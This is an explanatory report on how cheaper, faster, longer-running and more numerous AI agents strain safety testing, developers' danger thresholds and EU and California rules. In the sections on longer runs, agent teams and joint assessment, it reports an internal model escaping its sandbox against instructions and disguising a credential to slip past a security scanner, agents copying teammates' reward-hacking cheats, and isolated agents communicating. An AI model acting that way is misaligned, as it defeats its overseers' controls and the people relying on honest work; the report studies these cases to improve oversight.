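So far the company has seen no clear sign of harm from this. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Those measures can miss defects, though, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. The study does not isolate the effect of faster serving, because output also grew as developers used AI more, and better models arrived during the study. It does show how review responds when output rises, whatever the cause.

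Automated review is the obvious remedy, since a reviewing model can become faster and cheaper along with the agents it checks. A monitor that can pause an agent before a person looks at the alert would also remove most of the ten-minute delay in the example, though a person would still have to deal with its false alarms.

### Faster versions of released models

Developers sold several faster versions of released models in 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode*, the service runs the same model in a different configuration at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities." OpenAI's *Speed* describes a similar option in the coding agent Codex that runs GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 at 1.5 times the usual speed.

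Neither Anthropic's documentation nor OpenAI's Ultrafast announcement mentions new safety testing, though the companies may have run tests without publishing them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presents a model, released in February, that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on chips from Cerebras, which also supplies the hardware for Ultrafast. OpenAI did report putting this model through its standard evaluations, and concluded that it had no plausible chance of reaching the company's "high" capability threshold in cybersecurity or biology. Codex-Spark was a smaller model with new weights, whereas Ultrafast serves existing ones. In these cases, the companies published testing for new weights but not for higher speed alone.

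That practice is defensible for tests of what the model can do, provided the developer has confirmed that the faster service gives the same outputs. Changing chips can alter some answers, so the move to Cerebras hardware is a good time for an equivalence check like the one described earlier. Neither company published one with these services. Even if the outputs matched perfectly, the check would not show whether monitoring and human review can keep up with the faster agent.

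For now, price discourages people from running agents at high speed for long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to six times the standard rate at launch. An agent writing continuously at 2.5 times the standard speed would have cost up to 15 times as much per hour. Anthropic still recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and work where cost matters. But the price of fast mode has fallen, from $30 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6 at launch to $8 for the newer Opus 5.5. OpenAI's staff use Ultrafast for research, and can now run several rounds of a batch of experiments in a working day when one round used to run overnight.

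### Longer runs

A longer run gives an agent more time to succeed at its task and also more time to do something its user did not want. If the chance of an unwanted action were the same in every hour, a developer could estimate it from many short tests. Suppose hour-long tests show a chance of 1 in 10,000, which would mean a 0.5% risk over a 50-hour job. If the hourly chance instead climbs steadily from that level to 1 in 100 by the last hour, the risk over the whole job is about 22%, and one-hour tests would not reveal this however many the developer ran.

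OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) suggests that the chance can rise in this way. The company had given some staff access to an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and the model did things that OpenAI's existing deployment evaluations had not caught. In one case, it was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the competition's rules called for a submission to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then made the submission.

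In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved every step. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

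OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the agent had done. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI gave no detection rates and a replayed session doesn't always lead to the same behavior.

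This was a new model, so the incidents show a gap in OpenAI's tests rather than the effect of a serving change. Earlier models in the same competition gave up when they encountered the sandbox. More time would probably have made little difference, because they did not use the time they had. This suggests that the new model's persistence came from training. But a scaffold can also add some persistence by restarting an agent whenever it stops. Nobody has published a test of how much restarting changes the behavior of a model that used to give up.

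If a model does keep trying, the length of the test matters a great deal. A half-hour test would have ended before the internal model got out of its sandbox, although someone reading the log might have seen it trying. In documentation for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures capabilities at the maximum reasoning effort but safety behavior, such as responses to requests for forbidden content, at the lowest. The low setting represents the vast majority of use. Tests at that setting provide little evidence about behavior at the end of a long job, and a price cut would probably increase use most for long jobs.

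Many people already give agents long tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, about a quarter of individual Codex users in its sample had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. An automated judge estimated the task lengths from transcripts, so the figure is approximate. The lengths are also in human working time, and an agent may finish an eight-hour job much sooner.

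### More copies at once

The same chips can run ten times as many agents if each one needs a tenth of the computation. In his Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord considered the opposite case, in which agents need more computation. Fewer copies of a new model can then run on the day it is ready, so its immediate effect on the world is smaller. Ord cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could later run millions of copies of it.

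If a developer's chips could run 2 million agents in January and each agent needed a tenth of the computation by September, the same chips could then run 20 million. The developer could instead run 2 million agents ten times as fast, if the hardware allowed it, or 10 million twice as fast. Longer tasks would not reduce the number of agents running at once, but each agent would finish fewer tasks per day. The increase in numbers that Ord associated with a new model can therefore come months after the release, when no evaluation is due.

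These are limits on supply, and actual use may be lower because the developer may use the spare chips for training and customers may not want ten times as many agents. A customer's budget is often the tighter limit. If an agent uses a million tokens an hour, a company with $1,000 a day could run four around the clock at the January price and 41 at the September price. Some products also start several agents for the user. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 with an "ultra" mode that divides complex work among helper agents.

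People's time doesn't grow with the number of agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August, up from less than one before June. Even if the researchers did nothing but supervise, each hour of agent work could get at most 19 minutes of a person's attention. With ten times as many agents, that would fall to about two minutes.

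Agents still need some of that attention. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An evaluation of an agent working alone leaves out this help, so it may understate what a person and an agent can do together. It also doesn't show what happens when one person has so many agents that some keep working without help they would otherwise have had.

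### Agents that see each other's work

Agents working for unconnected customers can be tested one at a time, since they have no direct influence on each other. But agents on the same project often read each other's messages and code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could report the faulty test, but their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy it.

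When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights were fixed, so the difference came entirely from what the agents could see.

Rejecting the cheat reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record cheated. A monitor that blocks a bad action may therefore not be enough if other agents can see how it was done.

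For a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbors, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. One agent in each network was told to cheat in every round, and 64 always submitted honest work. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Other differences between the agents' positions in the network could explain part of that gap, so the experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that agents copied what they saw.

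A larger team did not cause cheating by itself. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But a larger team is more likely to contain a first cheater for others to copy. If each agent has an independent 2 in 159 chance of cheating, a team of ten has a 12% chance of containing at least one cheater, and a team of 100 has a 72% chance. The rate is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases, but the calculation shows how a price cut that lets a customer run ten times as many agents could make cheating more likely to spread.

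The results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating. In a team experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. In the networks, no agent cheated on the next problem. All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

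Agents may also interact when their developer doesn't intend them to. In August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate during an OpenAI evaluation.

### Assessing a company's agents together

One way to cover all three changes is to regularly assess a company's overall use of agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

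Because this kind of assessment looks at actual use, it can account for an increase in the speed or number of agents even if the company has released no new model. METR examined only internal use, so the assessment would not cover how a price cut affects outside customers. It was also a weak form of accountability, because the companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without public notice. METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026, so if a company had multiplied its agents tenfold in April, the change could have gone unassessed for more than half a year.

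## Can a price cut carry a model over a danger threshold?

Some capability thresholds in developers' safety policies depend partly on what a model costs, how fast it lets people work or how heavily a company relies on it, so the same weights can cross them months after release. Others, including most of those for weapons, are defined only by an ability, but developers still have to assume some budget when testing for it.

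### Replacing researchers at a competitive cost

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D), which concerns AI that could greatly speed up AI progress, has the most explicit cost term. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". The models must be able to do the whole job for at most five times what the staff cost.

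Suppose the staff cost $100 million a year and a model could do all their work for $2 billion. At 20 times the human cost, the model falls short of the threshold. If the cost of running it falls by 75%, the work costs $500 million, or 5 times the human cost, and the same weights meet the threshold. OpenAI made a larger cut, 80%, to the price of o3.

Such large cuts are unusual for a model already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that prices for unchanged weights fell by an average of 14% a year, and Zhu found an average of 7%. At those rates, a fourfold fall would take about 9 or 19 years. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed level of capability fell 13-fold a year, a rate at which a fourfold fall would take between six and seven months. A newer model would therefore usually reach the threshold first. But list prices may be a poor guide here, because Anthropic would be its own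 customer. A price cut that came out of its profit margin would not affect the ratio, while cheaper serving could carry a model over the threshold without any public price change.

Anthropic doesn't define which costs to compare, and that choice can matter more than the price cut. If $200 million of the $2 billion paid for something other than running the model, such as human supervision, the cost of running the model would have to fall to one-sixth. If those other costs were $500 million, no price cut would be enough. But people and models might both need $400 million of chips for experiments. Adding that to both totals gives $2.4 billion for the model and $500 million for people, a ratio of 4.8, and the model would meet the threshold without any price cut.

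A lower price can also partly make up for lower ability. If each attempt by a model costs as much as a researcher's but only one in 20 succeeds, each success costs 20 times as much as it would from a researcher who always succeeds. A 20-fold price cut could close that gap, but no price cut is enough if the model never succeeds at an essential part of the job.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a July revision, repeats the factor-of-5 clause word for word, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on a policy page updated on December 2. For now, the models' ability is the limiting factor. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. METR (2026) thought the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain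 about this.

Google's equivalent threshold has a stricter cost limit. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the automation level if it can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". A model that costs 20 times as much as the humans would need roughly a 20-fold cut instead of a fourfold one. "All-inclusive" presumably covers supervision and experiments. But "any" could mean every team or just one, and if one is enough, a model could reach the threshold by doing only the work that is easiest to automate.

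The framework dates from April and was still Google's newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) reports that Google listed Gemini 4 Argon as not having reached the automation level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but people were still involved.

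### Faster research

Anthropic's R&D threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a year of ordinary progress multiplied effective computation by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81.

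Cheaper serving could contribute to a doubling by letting the same chips run more research agents. Anthropic doesn't count a doubling that comes mainly from factors other than automation, such as more staff or more computation. Extra agents on the same chips would probably count as automation, since the agents do the added work, but the wording is open to interpretation.

The July revision made this test harder to meet. Suppose progress once reached 2 units a year without AI's help and would have slowed to 1 by now, but AI keeps it at 2. That would have met this part of the test under version 3.1, because it is double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. Version 3.4 also requires double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, so progress would have to reach 4. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace gives little cause to expect further acceleration.

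Anthropic has since declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. Meeting either test is enough, so a fourfold fall in serving costs would not change the threshold's status at Anthropic today. The factor-of-5 clause would matter again if the company withdrew its decision.

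The result of the pace test can also be close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward the threshold not having been crossed. Because that figure is so close to 2, even a modest increase in the agent work Anthropic could afford might have changed the result.

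OpenAI defines one threshold by calendar time. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it either is a superhuman research scientist or can produce a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that equivalent progress took 20 weeks in 2024. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

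Suppose OpenAI already needs only eight weeks: five for agents to write code and analyze results, and three for training runs. Serving the same agents five times as fast would cut the total to four weeks. If training alone took longer than four weeks, faster agents could not bring the total down that far. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

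The faster pace must also last "sustainably for several months", so the halt would come well after the serving change. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate first. At five times the 2024 pace, that would take about seven months. The critique also points out that OpenAI has not defined "several months" or a generational improvement, so nobody could say exactly when faster serving had carried a model over the threshold.

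OpenAI's lower level, High, depends on how many people can use the model. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. If the company's chips could run enough agents for only a fifth of its researchers, cutting the computation each agent needs to a fifth could extend that help to all of them.

Google's acceleration level applies only to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has substantially raised the pace of progress. A model that could speed up research but costs too much to use widely would not qualify. If a lower cost led Google's researchers to adopt it, the same weights could reach the level. Google expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows rather than from a single model.

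Changes in speed and cost can move a model in opposite directions relative to a danger threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If a model could replace Anthropic's researchers at four times their cost, doubling its running cost for extra speed would raise that to eight times, outside the factor of 5. A test based only on calendar time would reflect the extra speed but not the added expense.

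### Reliance on the model

Anthropic's policy lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The sabotage threshold covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive people, if this combination could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic has renamed the threshold since version 3.1 but kept the reliance condition the same.

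Of these conditions, only the ability to act and deceive comes from the weights. Suppose a developer can afford to have a model check 5% of the code used to train its successors. At a tenth of the cost, the model could check half of the code, and a sabotaged check would do more damage. Reliance can rise a lot in practice, as it did for automated code review at the software company in He et al.'s study, though the models were also improving.

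A lower price does not create reliance by itself, since the company still has to give the model the work and the access. The company therefore has more control over this threshold than over one that depends on what outside attackers can afford. However, Anthropic sets no figure for "highly relied on", so two people with the same usage data could disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

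Once a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protections against the model's own misbehavior before "large-scale internal deployment". If cheaper serving turned a small internal trial into large-scale use, the company would need those protections even though the model's capability level had not changed.

### Harms that become new at a lower cost

OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if it meets five criteria, including that it is "net new", meaning nobody could cause it with tools from around 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that was already possible on one hospital could count as new if AI made it possible on a thousand at once, if a student could now carry it out rather than only an intelligence service, or if it cost $10,000 instead of $1 million.

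A price cut can therefore change whether a harm counts as new. For example, an attack might cost $1 million with or without the model. If a price cut lowers the cost with the model to $100,000, the attack counts as new at that cost. It would still have to meet the other criteria, including severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

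The criterion helps OpenAI choose which risks to monitor, so a price cut would not by itself move a model from below the High level to above it. Because OpenAI already tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, a price cut would matter under this criterion mainly for a harm outside those categories.

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks comes closer to a cost condition, because it covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". In the running example, a thousand break-ins would cost $5 million in January and $500,000 in September. If computing costs limit an attacker, the price cut removes a bottleneck. But OpenAI's examples are models that automate whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, so a model that could do either might already have qualified at the January price.

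A model reaches Google's cyber threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't specify a cost or a minimum saving, such as tenfold, but Google DeepMind considered cost in the assessment for its Gemini 3 Pro report. It studied past high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate what they cost, and then asked how much a model could reduce that cost. Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, so it can rise when attempts become cheaper even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

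### Thresholds that name only an ability

The remaining thresholds are defined by what a model can do or help someone do. The definitions don't include the price of using the model, although some describe the user's resources.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | Budget in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | None |
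| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Google, weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | A range, without amounts |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | "Millions of dollars", as an example |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | The model working alone, or someone who gives it only a goal | None |

A price cut can't carry a model over a threshold that specifies no budget, if the threshold is read literally. If a model can help a novice make a known weapon with any amount of computation, it had that ability on the day of release, and a price cut would only make the ability easier to use. An advantage of this reading is that a developer couldn't argue that a dangerous model was safe because it was expensive.

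But nobody can apply it consistently. Language models assign some probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts even a very weak model would eventually write correct instructions for a weapon. A novice could not pay for those attempts or recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. To exclude such cases, a developer has to limit the number of attempts and the amount of text, and set a minimum success rate, before deciding whether a model can do something.

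Those decisions can determine the result. No model has completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with a budget under 30 million tokens. A model that needs that many would seem to lack the ability in a test capped at 10 million tokens and to have it in one capped at 50 million. The same problem can arise with OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which covers models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, but sets no limit on tokens or time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra, and restated the definition without adding a budget.

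OpenAI's biological threshold requires that the model give a novice meaningful help relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", but it doesn't specify how much access to the model the novice has. A test that gave one group unlimited use of a search engine would fit this wording whether the other group got an hour with the model or a month with a hundred agents.

Google builds the budget assumption into its evaluations by trying to use "appropriate" inference compute for the systems people are likely to build with the model. This fits each threat better than a single fixed amount would, but Google has to forecast what people will be able to afford.

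Google's framework also suggests why cost terms are more common in research thresholds than in weapons thresholds. Google doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence, and it knows its own salaries and computing costs. With weapons, other people may work much harder than the evaluators to get the most from a model, and the developer can only estimate what they would spend.

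Even a rough figure for the user's resources makes the hidden assumption easier to check. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars. If that team spent $1 million on tokens at the January price in the running example, it could buy 100 billion, or 10,000 times the tested budget of 10 million. Unless the model's performance had already leveled off, the test would have been far too small for that team even before any price cut. A novice with $100, however, could exceed the tested budget only after the September price cut.

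## When do laws and company policies call for a new assessment?

A price cut that takes users past the tested budget, or a model past a danger threshold, leads to a new assessment only if someone is required to do one. A few legal texts and company policies determine this, and most of them deal mainly with new models.

To compare the laws and policies, suppose the developer in the running example cuts its price from $10 to $1 per million tokens in September, as before, and also makes the service three times as fast. The weights, safeguards, features and rate limits stay the same, and an equivalence check finds no difference in the outputs. The latest evaluation is from January and stopped each attempt at 10 million tokens.

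None of the provisions below lists price as a reason for a new assessment. Several list factors that a lower price or a higher speed can change, so whether they call for a new assessment often depends on how broadly one reads them.

### Who has to follow the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Changing how a model is served doesn't add to its training computation, so it can't trigger this presumption.

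A developer can meet these duties by signing and following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), or it can show compliance in some other way. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the official text, the experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies and named OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model it covers.

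The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% in June 2025, before the duties took effect.

A developer's duty to assess risk continues even when a model's weights stay the same. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that want to follow the Code, quotes the Commission's guidelines, which require risk assessment "continuously for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", before and after release. The guidelines allow different kinds of assessment, with some measures running all the time and more thorough ones at intervals or before important decisions. The Code specifies when each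 kind is due.

### Lighter tests at trigger points

Under the Code, a full assessment means identifying the risks, analyzing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding protections if they are not. Between full assessments, developers must run lighter tests, which can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If the results are worrying, developers must look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

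Under the Code, the lighter tests are due at "appropriate trigger points", which can be defined by, for example, time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. An affordance is something the model's circumstances allow it to do, such as use a tool or draw on more computing power.

The text therefore allows developers to use inference compute as a trigger point but does not require it. They must choose trigger points, justify them in their safety frameworks and run the tests when those points are reached. A developer whose framework requires a test whenever $100 buys more tokens than the last evaluation allowed would have to test in September. A developer whose framework lists only training compute and new versions would not, unless the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, found that choice inappropriate. A developer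 that tests every three months would test by December anyway, but it could reuse the old budget.

METR's template shows that a reasonable-looking list of triggers for testing can easily miss a price cut for customers when the model's weights are unchanged. During development, the template calls for lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also calls for them after each round of further training, before new teams or tools get access, and before the company uses the model for significant internal operations.

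The template's rule for full assessments is broader. It covers material changes in the model's configurations and affordances, and in the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risks. A developer that assumed January's prices in that decision would have to assess the model again.

### When a Model Report is out of date

Before release, a developer that follows the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer has to update this report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioral tendencies) or affordances. Under the Code, such a change could come from further training, additional tools or an "increase in inference compute".

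Here inference compute is an example of something that can create a duty, not an item the developer may leave off its own list. It is hard to say whether a price cut counts as an increase in inference compute.

On a narrow reading it doesn't, because the developer has not made the model reason for longer or raised any limit. A request of a given length needs no more computation than it did in January, and may need less if the saving came from more efficient software. On a broader reading, the test is how much computation people can use, and an attacker with $100 can now use ten times as much.

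Other parts of the Code support the broader reading. Under one of its introductory principles, developers should consider "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them. An appendix lists access to computing power as a source of systemic risk, along with the number of users and the number and capacity of people who might misuse the model. Under another principle, readers should interpret every measure in light of the Code's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer would struggle to argue that it served this purpose if it ignored a tenfold rise in how much inference attackers can afford because no single request had become longer.

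The increase in speed fits the text more easily, because the same appendix lists "rapid inference" and running many copies in parallel, and gives faster operation as an example of what more computing power allows. This reading is still somewhat arguable, because the list mixes affordances with "other systemic risk sources".

Under either reading, the change must also affect the reasoning in the January report. Suppose the developer had argued that the model was safe to release because an attacker with $100 would succeed only 2% of the time. The price cut undermines that argument unless the developer had already tested attempts of 100 million tokens and found no danger. The Code sets no numerical threshold for a material change, so a tenfold price cut could require an update for one model and not for another.

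A developer can remove much of this uncertainty in advance. Its Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the report's reasoning would no longer hold, and under the Code any of these conditions is grounds for an update once it occurs. A developer could write, for example, that its reasoning fails once an attempt of 100 million tokens costs less than $200. Such an attempt cost $1,000 in January and costs $100 in September, so the update would be due whatever "increase in inference compute" means. Outsiders might never see the condition, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries of these reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk.

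The effects of a price cut can also create a duty later. The Code's grounds for updating the report include material changes in how people use a model and developments that make the original tests a poor guide to real conditions. If customers responded to the lower price by running agents for days instead of minutes, the developer would have a reason to update the report, even if the price cut alone had not been sufficient reason.

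### Before or after the price cut

The Code sets two deadlines for an update. If a deliberate change to a model prompts the update, the developer must finish the full assessment before putting the change on the market. In other cases, the developer has a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

The stricter deadline probably doesn't apply to a price cut. The Code's glossary describes versions of a model as differing in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and a price is not much like any of these. The deadline is more likely to apply to a faster service, especially if the developer sells it as a separate mode with its own name.

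The choice of deadline could delay a launch by weeks. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer under the stricter deadline would have to plan a faster mode at least a month ahead. The developer could reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It could also take up to 15 extra business days to submit the full report if it sends an interim version at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

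Repeating January's test unchanged would not be enough. In a full assessment, developers have to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and the Code mentions adjusting inference compute, rate limits and scaffolds for this purpose. If those people can now afford 100 million tokens per attempt, a test that stops at 10 million doesn't meet this requirement. The Code doesn't state how much money to assume they have, though for a different threat, the theft of a model's weights, it requires developers to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

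### The six-month update

Developers also have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This update requires a full assessment too, apart from the parts that are still appropriate. The Code allows three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
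- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

In the test case, the developer could have skipped the July update because nothing had changed since January. In September, the serving speed triples. If speed is an affordance, the exception that allowed the skip no longer applies, and an update is arguably due immediately because the last report is more than six months old.

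The exception for unchanged models doesn't include the word "materially", so under a literal reading even a 5% increase in speed would end it. Developers adjust their serving software too often for that to be workable. The AI Office could ignore small changes under the Code's principle that assessments should be proportionate to the risk, but the text doesn't define how small a change must be.

A developer might also try to use the third exception by comparing the September service with the January one. The weights are the same, so benchmark scores at the same budget would match. The developer must consider known differences in capabilities, propensities and safety measures, a list that omits affordances. But the exception also fails if the developer foresees a materially different way for the harm to happen, or has any other good reason to think the risk has materially increased. An attacker's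 tenfold larger budget could be such a reason.

The six-month duty has a larger gap for older models. Once a developer has released several better models, the January model may no longer be among its most capable, in which case the six-month updates are no longer required. The developer must still correct an outdated report, but that depends on it noticing that something has changed.

### California's SB 53

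California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" one. The report must include the model's release date, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer.

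The test case probably doesn't trigger this duty. "Modified" most naturally refers to the model, which the developer has not changed. Calling the service substantially different because it has a tenth of the January price and three times the speed would stretch the California wording much further than the broad reading stretches the EU Code, because the California phrase has no accompanying list of examples that mentions inference compute or speed.

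The law's scope also depends on training. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or material modification. The computation that customers use doesn't count toward that total.

SB 53 could still require a new assessment indirectly. Large developers must write, publish and implement a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, and must review it at least once a year. If a developer's framework promised a new test after a large price cut, the developer would have to run it, but a statement that it might test again would leave little to enforce. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Secure Privacy.

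When Anthropic announced its framework for SB 53, it recommended a similar federal law under which developers would publish safety documents at deployment and update them "if models are substantially modified". Even if Congress adopted that proposal in full, the test case could have the same status under federal law as it does under California's.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Company policies can go further than the law, and some came before it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with a published policy of this kind, the earliest from September 2023. OpenAI published the second version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025.

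OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. Besides new models, this can include a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the existing report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features.

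So a model can come under the framework again without any change to its weights. A tenfold price cut is not much like OpenAI's three examples, though, because it mostly lets users do more of what they could already do, while each example lets them do something that was impossible before at any price. But the examples are not a complete list, and the second half of the test may matter more, because a report can stop being applicable for reasons unrelated to features.

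The report on safeguards is more likely to fail than the report on capabilities. A tenfold price cut lets an attacker make ten times as many attempts for the same money, so a report that accepted the January risk of a harmful answer might no longer describe the service. The report on capabilities could fail similarly, because OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get from the model.

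If the developer in the test case had OpenAI's policy, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, would decide whether the framework applied when this was unclear. If the committee decided that it did, the developer would first have to run a set of automated tests. The committee could then conclude that the model had not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert testing. The framework does not define how large a price cut must be to count as significant, and outsiders would not necessarily learn that the committee had considered one.

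In another passage, OpenAI says it treats any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. It tracks those improvements and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". This passage applies more clearly to better scaffolds than to lower prices, and it leaves OpenAI to decide when to reassess.

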